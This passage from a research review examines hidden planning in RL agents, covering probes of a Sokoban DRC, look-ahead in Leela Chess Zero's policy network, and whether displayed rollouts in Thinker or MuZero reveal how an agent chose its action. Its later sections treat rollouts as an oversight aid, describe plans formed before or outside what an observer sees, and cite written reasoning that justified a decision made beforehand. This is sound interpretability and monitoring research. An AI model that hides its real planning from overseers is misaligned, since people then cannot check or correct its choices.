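The DRC clearly meets two parts of Bush and colleagues' three-part test. It forms plans, since the probes recover connected routes long before the agent follows them. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Interventions show that these plans influence the agent's actions.

The remaining part, evaluating plans by predicting their consequences, is harder to establish. Bush and colleagues cite the corridor levels and the redirected boxes as evidence. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about their study, argues that the network's grid-shaped memory acts as an implicit world model. It predicts where the boxes will go, the most important consequence in Sokoban, but doesn't capture the full rules of the game.

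Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious, concluding with low confidence that the DRC doesn't search, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating each and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that it holds several complete plans at once, and they couldn't find separate values for separate plans. A probe could read the value of the current situation very accurately, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

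The two groups may disagree less than it seems. A network could keep a single map, detect that part of it won't work, and repair that part without assigning values to two complete plans. This would count as evaluation under Bush and colleagues' test but not as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. In the corridor levels, the plan changes when a predicted path reaches the square that the box would block, which supports this interpretation.

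The agent's checking is unreliable, though. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target, the kind of conflict that Bush and colleagues' agent resolved elsewhere. The DRC probably meets the three-part test for planning, but the evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms and uses them.

### How far the finding extends

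The finding doesn't depend on having three layers and three ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC with one layer and one tick, and its box map had an F1 score of 72.3%. The map predicted nearby pushes well but distant ones less well.

Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a residual network with nine blocks and no memory. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the full DRC, although the two figures come from different sets of levels. The plan improved through the early and middle layers, but not from one move to the next, because the network recomputes it for every board. They call this plan causal too, but they describe only probing experiments on this network, so the evidence that it uses the plan is much weaker than for the DRC. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network, and preliminary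 results from DRC agents that play a simplified Pac-Man.

Almost all the other evidence comes from one puzzle, Sokoban, which suits the DRC unusually well. The network stores separate numbers for each square, and its 3x3 kernels pass information between neighbouring squares, which is also how boxes move. Boxes and targets are visible from the start, so a search in both directions has obvious starting points. Few real tasks have this structure. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan.

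A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to test for. If Bush and colleagues had tested only for a list of future actions, they might have concluded that the DRC has no plan. They chose their two concepts by thinking about how Sokoban works, which would be much harder in a task that people understand less well. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted some of these concepts for their own probes, and the two studies share an author. The second study therefore confirms the finding in a separately trained network, but it did not discover the same map independently.

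### What carries over to an agent with a workspace

The DRC shows that training on reward alone can produce planning in a network's activations. An agent with a workspace could therefore learn hidden planning even if nobody trained its policy network to imitate a search.

The residual-network results are also relevant to Thinker, because the convolutional network in its actor has no memory either. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the residual network's plan developed mostly in the first four blocks, and Thinker's actor has six. But the actor's input is quite different, so these results are only a reason not to dismiss the possibility that it plans internally.

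The DRC can't show whether a network would learn to plan internally when it doesn't have to. It could plan only in its activations, whereas an agent with a workspace can do at least some of its planning in rollouts.

The DRC's habit of walking in circles also suggests a problem for experiments on workspace agents. An agent may benefit from an imaginary step only because its network runs once more, whatever the rollout contains. This is a real possibility for the maze network of Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, whose rollouts give it no new information. An experimenter could test this by replacing the rollouts with blank steps that take just as long. If the agent still played well, the benefit would come from the extra computation, and the rollouts would reveal little about how the agent chose its move.

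Researchers would also need new labels for their probes, because an agent with a workspace both makes moves in the game and tries moves in imagination. One probe could predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square in the game. Another could predict the direction in which the agent will next imagine pushing a box off that square, and a test for steering would need this second probe.

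Bush and colleagues' levels with a short and a long route would suit that test. An experimenter could write "never" across the short route before the first rollout and see whether the rollouts explored only the long one. If the rollouts still showed the short route as better but the agent took the long one, the plan would be affecting the action directly rather than through the rollouts.

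## Does the policy network of a search-based chess engine look ahead on its own?

In some hard tactical positions, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero does look ahead on its own. This chess engine, built on AlphaZero's design, chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search guided by the policy network. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search and found that it represents a move from later in a line of play and relies on that representation when choosing the current move. It is much less certain how often the network does this, or whether it compares several lines.

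Leela is more like a workspace agent than the DRC is, because it normally acts through an explicit search. It is also easier to interpret than Thinker, whose actor receives information about its own rollouts. Leela's policy network receives a chess position and nothing from the search tree. It therefore does the same computation on a given position whether the search is on or off, so a plan in its activations can't have been copied from the current search.

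### One token per square

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer processes a list of items called tokens, which in a language model are usually pieces of words. In Leela, they are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

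The attention step has 24 heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which determines how much information one square takes from the other. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

After the last layer, a *policy head* scores each legal move using only the vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares of those moves. A separate *value head* estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

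Jenner and colleagues report that the network has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put the figure at about 95 million. The network learned by distillation, imitating the results of searches that an earlier Leela network had guided.

Without search, the network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Jenner and colleagues report that, playing this way, it has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues' bot had lower ratings, between 2,099 and 2,306 depending on the time limit, but it played only other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random.

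### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and the best line of play for both sides. They number both players' moves in one sequence, so the first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The knight move just loses a piece unless White has seen the rook move.

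The researchers discarded puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough to solve them. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect its activations to represent the best line. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Many of them involve sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set.

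### What happens when a future move is corrupted

Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching to each puzzle, using a slightly altered position that strongly changed the main network's output but barely changed the smaller network's. They patched one square at one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

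In the early layers, only the altered square mattered much. In the late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most, because the policy head reads the move from there. In the layers between, the target square of the third move became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the remaining squares averaged 0.55.

A fall of 1.88 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1, so its odds fall to 0.15 and its probability to 13%. A move at 90% would fall to about 58%. A smaller fall of 0.55 in log odds would take a move from 50% to 37%.

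The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### How the information travels

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger effect than any other. It often moves information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight for this pair of squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. Setting this one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

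Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads that follow how a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece making that move. For example, if the third move is a rook to h4, the network can still represent that move but is less able to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

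This experiment comes closest to showing evaluation, the hardest part of Bush and colleagues' three-part test, because it interferes with the predicted consequences of a future move. It isn't conclusive, since these heads probably also have many simpler functions.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. Given the first move's target square t₁, it computes a score for every square y:

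score(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c

Here h(y) is the vector of activations for square y, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. The formula compares two squares in the same way an attention head does. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square for the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. This accuracy was measured on puzzles that have one clearly best line and that the network solves, so it would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

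### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where pieces land. In type 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one. In type 123, all three land on different squares.

The network's behaviour depended heavily on the type. L12H12 was the most important head for type 112 but mattered less for other types. In types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in type 11223 but almost none in type 11233.

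Probes became less accurate with each move further ahead. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though higher than that of probes on a random network. The count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh move is the network's own fourth. "Seven moves ahead" therefore refers to the weakest signal Cruz found, and the network may not reliably calculate that far.

In some longer puzzles, L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move when the same pattern of landing squares appeared later in the line. Cruz takes this as a sign of a mechanism that doesn't depend on how far ahead the move is. L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in lines that don't.

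Cruz then looked for signs of search, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave about equal probability. Patching the target square of the third move in line B often made the network more likely to choose A, and patching that of the third move in line A often made it more likely to choose B. So the network seems to represent future moves from both lines.

But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering B's score automatically makes A more likely. The network might score each line separately and compare them only in its output layer. That could count as a very simple search over two lines, but it is far from the step-by-step exploration of Leela's tree search. An experimenter could learn more by checking whether patching line B also changes A's score before the network converts scores to probabilities.

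### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens when look-ahead and the network's final choice disagree. They used the *logit lens*, which shows the move a network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. To apply it, they set the output of every later layer to zero, kept the scaling steps in between, and passed the result through the normal policy head.

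The network gets stronger with depth, though not steadily. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers (numbered 0 to 14), the one that stopped after layer 5 had a rating of 993, and the one that stopped after layer 10 had only 1,082. Stopping after layer 13 gave 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268.

In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network could finish the line after the first move, meaning that it gave each of its own later moves a probability above 50% when the game reached that point.

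In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate. About half of those are mates in two, which a player who reliably looked even one step ahead would find.

An intermediate layer could find some of these moves by luck. The solution's first move is a check, a capture or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, and the early and middle layers tend to like aggressive moves anyway. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten set:

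- Patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by more than 95% of patches to random squares did in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way.
- Zeroing the key weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing all the others in 61.6% of the puzzles.
- Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

These results show that look-ahead was present, but not that it produced the intermediate solution. To test whether it did, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the key weight in L12H12 and the corresponding weight in another head, L13H3, displaced the correct move from first place in 44.4% of these puzzles, while a comparable cut to other weights did so in 7.5%. Information can also take other routes, so 44.4% probably underestimates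 how often the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, but many of these solutions may still have come from heuristics.

### Why the network changes its mind

Sandmann and colleagues' explanation is that the last layers apply a learned preference for safe play. They measured this with concepts from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose handwritten evaluation function includes terms such as king safety and threats. For each concept c and layer ℓ, they calculated

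Δc(ℓ) = Σₘ πℓ(m) · [c(after move m) − c(now)]

where πℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. This is how much the concept would change on average if the network chose its move at that layer. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

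To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, the researchers identified the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way at layer 13. This raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions had far less effect.

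The intervention restored solutions that the network had already found, and it also let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. It makes the network play more boldly, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The researchers checked whether the shift merely favours checks, captures and sacrifices, and found that this explains only part of the effect.

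In ordinary games, the preference for safety is probably useful. The final layer makes the network much stronger overall, and a sacrifice that looks promising in an ordinary position may well just lose a piece.

### Is the training target to blame?

Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the network learned to prefer the safe move from the search results it was trained to match. They ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. That move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

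By the network's own training loss, the policy after layer 13 was closer to the target than the final policy in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. Training on the forgotten puzzles would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution. The researchers think these positions most likely never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in the positions it did see.

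Distillation can thus teach a network to look ahead without teaching it when to trust the result.

### Look-ahead or a large stock of tactical patterns?

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A network might learn thousands of patterns such as "if I sacrifice here and the opponent captures, my rook mates on that square". Each pattern contains a future move, so a probe could find the move, and patching its representation would change the network's choice. The network would still be looking ahead, but it might do little to evaluate where the move leads.

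The differences between puzzle types and the missed mates in two fit this explanation quite well. However, the piece-movement heads suggest that the network does compute some consequences, and L12H12 works at more than one distance. Cruz suggests testing networks on chess with slightly different rules, which could help because stored patterns should fail more often than look-ahead when a piece moves in an unfamiliar way.

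The value head offers another clue. In forgotten puzzles, it gave the network an average win probability of only 21.6% before the solution move, but 75.6% after it. Sandmann and colleagues compared the first figure with the average over the network's own choices:

V(now) ≈ Σₘ π(m) · V(after move m)

This average is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct output. The solution contributes 12.8 points of it, because the policy gives that move a probability of about 17%. A search that had found the solution would base its estimate mainly on the best move, which would put the win probability much nearer to 76%. So even where the network represents the winning line, its estimate for the current position doesn't reflect how good that line is. This counts against the idea that the network evaluates lines the way a search does.

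None of the studies establishes how common look-ahead is. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which they expected to find it, and they don't claim that the network uses it everywhere. The network may also look ahead in the puzzles they removed, even if a weaker network can solve those by heuristics. Someone could estimate the frequency by sampling positions from ordinary games, taking the line the network would play, and repeating the patching on the third move of that line.

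### With the search switched back on

In the complete engine, the policy network only supplies the search's prior. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with different limits on the number of nodes (positions in the search tree). They compared the normal network with a version whose policy comes from layer 13. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move.

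| Nodes | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, normal policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With one node, the engine plays the network's top move. The normal policy scores 0% and 100% in that row because of how the researchers sorted the puzzles.

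A search of eight nodes solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles. The final policy still gives the solution a median probability of 16%, so the search usually tries it early, and the value head then rates the resulting position as good. At least in these puzzles, the safety preference therefore mostly delays finding the solution rather than preventing it. It would matter more in very fast games, or in a system with no search to correct it.

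When the network's look-ahead raises the probability of a sacrifice, the search tries the sacrifice sooner, but the search tree doesn't record why. This mildly steers the search, although with enough nodes the search tends to reach the same move anyway.

Leela is good evidence that look-ahead can develop inside the policy network of an agent that also searches explicitly. It is weaker evidence about agents such as Thinker, because Leela's network never receives the search results as input and so couldn't have learned to rely on them instead of looking ahead itself.

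The three studies also leave open how much the network's look-ahead contributes to the moves the full engine plays. Zeroing the key weights in L12H12 and L13H3 throughout a search and counting the puzzles solved at each node limit would give a first estimate. If the engine needed many more nodes to find the same moves, the look-ahead would be saving the search a lot of work, whereas little change would mean that the search already does almost all of that work.

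## What can an observer conclude from the rollouts an agent displays?

An observer can usually tell what the agent's world model predicted, and often what the agent will do next. The rollouts alone don't show whether the policy network also planned, because they can look the same either way.

People who call an agent with a workspace "transparent" may mean any of three claims:

1. The display shows what the world model computed.
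2. The agent's action depends on the display.
3. Nothing else in the agent plans.

The evidence for the first claim is good for Thinker and weaker for agents whose imagined states are hard to read. The second claim holds for several agents, to a degree that varies with the task. No experiment covered here supports the third claim. Hidden planning mainly casts doubt on this third claim, because the predicted boards can still be correct and the rollouts can still influence the action when a policy network plans in its activations.

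In *Thinker*, Chung and colleagues list interpretability among the advantages of their design: "We can visualize the agent's plan prior to its execution". They contrast this with a neural network that absorbs the model and plans as a black box, but this contrast leaves out an agent that could have a visible plan and a hidden one at the same time. The claim is fair for Sokoban in that the predicted boards are nearly perfect, and a person can watch the agent try four rollouts and then follow one of them. To see anything comparable in a DRC agent, someone has to train probes on its activations.

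### Are the displayed predictions accurate?

A display can misrepresent what the world model computed, or it can correctly show a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

Thinker's rollouts largely avoid misrepresenting its imagined states, because its world model predicts boards as part of its normal operation. MuZero's imagined states are activations, so a person needs a decoder to turn them into pictures. When a decoded picture looks wrong, the error could be in the model's state or in the decoder. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero with such a decoder in two board games and three Atari games. They found that the model became less accurate over longer simulations, although MuZero still played well because its planning corrected for the errors.

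Wrong predictions are easier to detect, since an observer can compare them with what happens next. *GreenWAM* (2026) makes this comparison for a world action model, a robot policy that generates a video of the near future together with its actions. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the predictions typically had about one-ninth the squared pixel error of a guess that repeated the last camera frame. In randomized scenes, the robot succeeded in 85% of the runs with the most accurate predictions but only 27% of those with the least accurate. This gap may arise because the policy depends on its predictions, or because unusual scenes make both predicting and acting harder.

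A rollout can also leave out information. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a world model for a simulated car. They trained a probe to detect obstacles in the states that the model computed from real observations, and it reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On imagined states, the same probe's AUC fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps. The planner's measure of uncertainty did no better than chance at flagging the obstacles.

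This case study covered a single training run, but it shows that an agent's activations can contain information that its rollouts lack. A policy network with a direct path to the observations might steer around an obstacle that never appeared in the workspace.

### Predicting the next five actions

The best evidence that displayed plans are useful comes from a 2024 study by Chung and colleagues. They trained a separate network to predict the next five actions of MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA agents in Sokoban. They trained each agent on 25 million game steps and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right.

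In the baseline, the predictor received only the current board and current action. In the main test, it also received MuZero's most-visited rollout, Thinker's rollouts and tree representations, or the activations of DRC or IMPALA.

After training on 50,000 game steps, the predictor got all five actions right 87% of the time when given MuZero's plan, compared with 40% without it. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's rollouts produced a similar gain, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

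The MuZero agent in this study used Thinker's world model instead of its own, so its plan included readable boards. The result therefore applies to a version of MuZero that is easier to interpret than the standard one.

The moderate gains for the other two agents are harder to explain. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may only represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. A gain of this size is not evidence of a plan, because activations from IMPALA, their example of an agent that doesn't plan, also helped. It doesn't rule out a plan either, since Bush and colleagues later decoded detailed box routes from a DRC with probes designed for the purpose.

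#### Events that the agent has no reason to track

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the predictor could predict an event. They painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game or the reward, and used the predictor to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

The plans of MuZero and Thinker significantly improved these predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues think DRC and IMPALA probably ignored the blue square because it did not affect their reward. The world model did represent the square, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce the whole board, without any information about which event they would try to predict.

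The strongest argument for a workspace as an aid to oversight is probably that its rollouts can show side effects that people care about but that don't change the agent's reward. Training on reward does little to make a policy network represent these effects, but designers can train a world model to predict them.

#### When the world model is poor

To test less favourable conditions, Chung and colleagues made the world model inaccurate by shrinking it, randomly replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the player up to one step away from its true position. The smaller model sometimes predicted boards in which a box had passed through a wall and the blue square was missing. In the other two settings, the player faded or vanished from the predicted boards.

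Chung and colleagues also ran the DRC and IMPALA policies inside a learned world model for five steps and compared these simulations with the agents' plans as sources of information. In the poor models, action prediction generally worsened less for the planning agents than for the simulated policies. They explain that a search can still find sensible moves if its rewards and values are good, even when its predicted boards are not. A simulated policy may behave strangely when it receives boards unlike any it saw in training. The results for the blue square were mixed.

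In these conditions, the sequence of moves in a rollout was more reliable than the pictures. An observer could still learn from the rollout which way the agent would go when the pictures showed an impossible board.

### Why a good prediction doesn't reveal the reason

When the world model was accurate, simulations of DRC and IMPALA predicted those agents' actions even better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans predicted theirs. DRC and IMPALA never used the world model to choose an action, and Chung and colleagues ran the simulations only to help the predictor. They could therefore forecast a DRC agent's next five moves very well without reading anything about the plan in its activations.

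The same applies to an agent that has a workspace. The predictor only has to predict the moves, so it can be right whether the network planned them or used a heuristic.

In principle, a predictor might not need the plan at all. Sokoban's rules are deterministic, and Chung and colleagues had the agents always take their top choice, so the board should almost determine MuZero's next five moves. A perfect predictor could therefore approach 100% from the board alone. The rise from 40% to 87% measures how much easier the plan makes the task for a predictor with limited ability and limited training data.

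The remaining 13% of errors also don't measure hidden planning, because they could have occurred without any planning in the policy network. MuZero searches again before every move, so it may abandon the rollout that the predictor received. The predictor also received only one of MuZero's rollouts and may have misinterpreted it in some cases.

Hidden planning need not cause prediction errors. If a network plans a route in its activations and the rollouts then follow that route, the predictor will do well.

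### How Thinker's actions relate to its rollouts

Chung and colleagues analysed 20,000 stages of play and found that Thinker tended to continue good rollouts and reset after bad ones, where the return was low compared with the value estimate for the real board. When they allowed rollouts of ten moves, the agent searched much deeper. They compare this to how people keep thinking about a promising plan instead of extending many plans by one step each.

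Most of the agent's real moves had the highest visit count or rollout return among the possible moves. Of the three measures compared (visit count, mean rollout return and maximum rollout return), maximum return best predicted the agent's choice.

These patterns fit the claim that the action depends on the display, but they are correlations. The visit counts are the weakest evidence, because the actor chooses the imaginary moves as well as the real one. If it already favours "right", it may imagine "right" most often and then play it. The returns are more independent because they come from the world model, but that model learns its values from the agent's own games. If a hidden plan usually works, the world model will assign high values to the boards along its route, even if the actor never compares those values.

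The resets are harder to explain without some influence from the model's predictions, because the actor behaves differently after a poor rollout than after a good one. The resets show that the display, or the accompanying hidden state, affects what the agent imagines next, which is not quite the same as affecting what it does in the game.

Jensen and colleagues hypothesize that when an animal's brain replays possible paths, the replays should affect later behaviour differently depending on whether the paths lead to high-value or low-value places. An experimenter could make a similar comparison in Thinker by restarting the agent many times from the same board, letting it sample different imaginary moves, and checking whether it becomes more likely to choose "right" after rollouts of that move happen to go well.

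### Does the action depend on what a person can see?

Researchers have tested this most directly in robots. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the generated futures inside running policies but left the current camera image unchanged. In one test they mixed noise into the activations that represent the future frames. In another they swapped the earlier and later parts of the future.

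Even the strongest noise changed the policies' actions by less than 1% and did not substantially affect success. Reversing the order changed the actions by 2.3–2.4% on familiar tasks and reduced success by 6–11%. On tasks with unfamiliar conditions, such as new camera angles, lighting or layouts, it changed the actions by 12.8–14.4% and reduced success by 24–32%.

So the futures do affect the actions, but mainly through their order in time. This is a problem for an observer, who will mostly look at what the pictures show. However, Tang and colleagues corrupted the content with noise rather than substituting a different, coherent future. A policy might tolerate a noisy picture of a gripper reaching for a cup but respond strongly to a clear picture of it reaching for a plate.

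Dependence on rollouts also seems to vary with the task. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to predict video but removed the video generation when the robot acted. On a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for two versions that generated future video. When video prediction was also left out of training, success fell to 83.8%. As in MuZero, much of the benefit remained in the network after the rollouts were removed.

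This doesn't hold everywhere. *iWAM* (2026) reports that the policy performs much worse without generated futures on unseen tasks and environments. *Utility-WAM* (2026) compares a policy's actions with and without a generated future, and finds that the differences are helpful on long tasks, largely redundant on standard ones and sometimes very harmful on tasks that require precision. An observer who establishes that a robot relies on its display when folding a towel therefore can't assume it does when picking up a cup.

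Even when a displayed rollout is correct, the agent may misinterpret it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a world model hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted its simulations. If an agent misinterprets a rollout, a person who reads the same rollout could wrongly predict what the agent will do.

### When the plan comes first

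A Thinker agent is in a level with a left box and a top box. If it moves the top box first, the two boxes will block each other in a corridor twelve moves later. Suppose the value-policy network predicts this from the real board before the first rollout. It gives "right", which pushes the left box, a probability of 0.9 in the base policy, and the actor settles on that move.

The actor still has 19 imaginary steps, which it uses on four rollouts. All four begin with "right" and differ only in where the box goes afterwards. The best has a return of 7.7. The agent then plays "right" and follows that rollout for five moves.

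An observer who checks this record will find nothing wrong. The rollouts correctly predict the next five moves and the resulting boards, and the agent's action begins both the most visited branch and the one with the highest return. But the important choice was which box to move first, and the agent made it before running any rollouts. The corridor is twelve moves away, so the five-move rollouts don't reach it. The top box never moves in the workspace, much as a move with a low prior can be missing from MuZero's search. The observer can't tell whether the agent had a good reason to reject moving the top box first, had a bad one, or never considered it.

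There are two versions of this case. The rollouts may be a real check, so that the actor would change its mind if "right" turned out badly. Or the actor may ignore them. In normal play, both versions can look just like an agent whose rollouts make the choice:

| Observation or test | Rollouts make the choice | Plan first, rollouts can overrule it | Plan first, rollouts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
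| Predicted boards are accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action begins the best rollout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollouts predict the next five actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False returns change the action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan exists before the first rollout | No | Yes | Yes |

An observer can check the first three rows by watching. The last two require someone to intervene in the agent or read its activations.

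Checking that the action and the imagined future agree would not show whether the agent used that future to choose the action, either. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses this kind of check for robots, inferring the robot's motion from the generated video and comparing it with the actions the policy generated alongside the video. A high score means the two describe compatible motions, which would also be true if the policy had chosen the motion first and the video merely illustrated it.

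### Giving the actor less to plan with

One remedy is to remove some of the direct paths. Chung and colleagues tried a version of this with the actor that received only the tree representation, but that agent's base policy was weak, so it is hard to judge how much the restriction hurt performance. Measuring the effect would require training the standard agent, with its learned base policy, both with and without the hidden state.

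Even then, hidden planning could continue in the value-policy network, which supplies the values and the base policy. Designers can't remove those outputs, because Thinker fails to learn without them. One proposal is to require the network to estimate each value from the predicted board alone, so that the value would at least be based on something the observer can see. However, the network could then no longer ignore an inaccurate predicted board, as it can now.

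Designers may also do the opposite to improve performance. Thinker sometimes did worse on Atari than an ordinary agent, and Chung and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's hidden state is harder to learn from than the actual frames. They propose that future versions show the actor the true and predicted frames directly. This might improve its play, but it would also let more information through the direct path.

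Chung and colleagues' actor played Sokoban about as well without a memory, and its training took three days instead of seven. Removing the memory probably makes the agent only slightly more transparent, though, because the memory never received the positions of the walls and boxes.

Chung and colleagues randomly masked the tree representation. Doing the same to the hidden state might make the direct paths easier to test, but nobody seems to have tried it. If the actor had sometimes trained without the hidden state, an experimenter could later remove it without giving the actor an unfamiliar input.

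### Editing the rollouts

In Thinker, an experimenter could test whether an action depends on the display by exchanging the hints for two moves. Let T be the true tree representation, T′ the version with the hints for "right" and "up" exchanged, and h the model's hidden state. The dependence of "right" on the hints is then

D = p(right | T, h) − p(right | T′, h)

Suppose the best return is 7.7 for "right" and 1.5 for "up", and the actor normally plays "right" with probability 0.95. If the exchange lowers this probability to 0.10, D is 0.85, and the hints largely determine the move. If the probability falls only to 0.90, D is 0.05, and something else must account for the choice.

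This test is still a proposal for Thinker, but researchers have tried similar ones elsewhere. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) edits the reasoning that a robot policy writes before it moves. In one experiment, the policy received a corrupted instruction together with the reasoning it would have written for the correct one, which repaired the robot's behaviour. Incorrect reasoning corrupted the behaviour, most severely in tasks where only the language specified the goal.

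The timing of the edit matters because an actor with memory may have stored the true returns before the experimenter changes them. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that request processed images while they reason. It corrupts each image as it arrives and lets the model continue from there, because replaying a finished sequence with different images would leave some of the original visual evidence in it. In Thinker, an experimenter would likewise have to edit the results from the first imaginary step onward, or use the memoryless actor.

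Edited rollouts can also be implausible. If the hints give a high return for pushing a box into a corner, but the hidden state shows the box stuck there, a good actor might reasonably ignore the hints. A small D would then show only that the actor ignores impossible evidence, so the experimenter should choose pairs of moves that both look reasonable on the board. Even if D is large, the agent could still have used a hidden plan to choose which rollouts to run.

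### Probing before the first rollout

Probing the actor before its first imaginary step could detect a plan formed before the rollouts. This is still a proposal for agents like Thinker, but researchers have run comparable experiments on language models that write out their reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would decide to use a tool. In some cases the probes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the activations along the direction of the decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

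Decisions don't always form so early. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a policy at four points in its written reasoning and found that the decision formed late. It also warns that a probe at the end may find only information copied from the reasoning the model has just written. Similarly, a late probe in Thinker may find only a copy of the rollouts.

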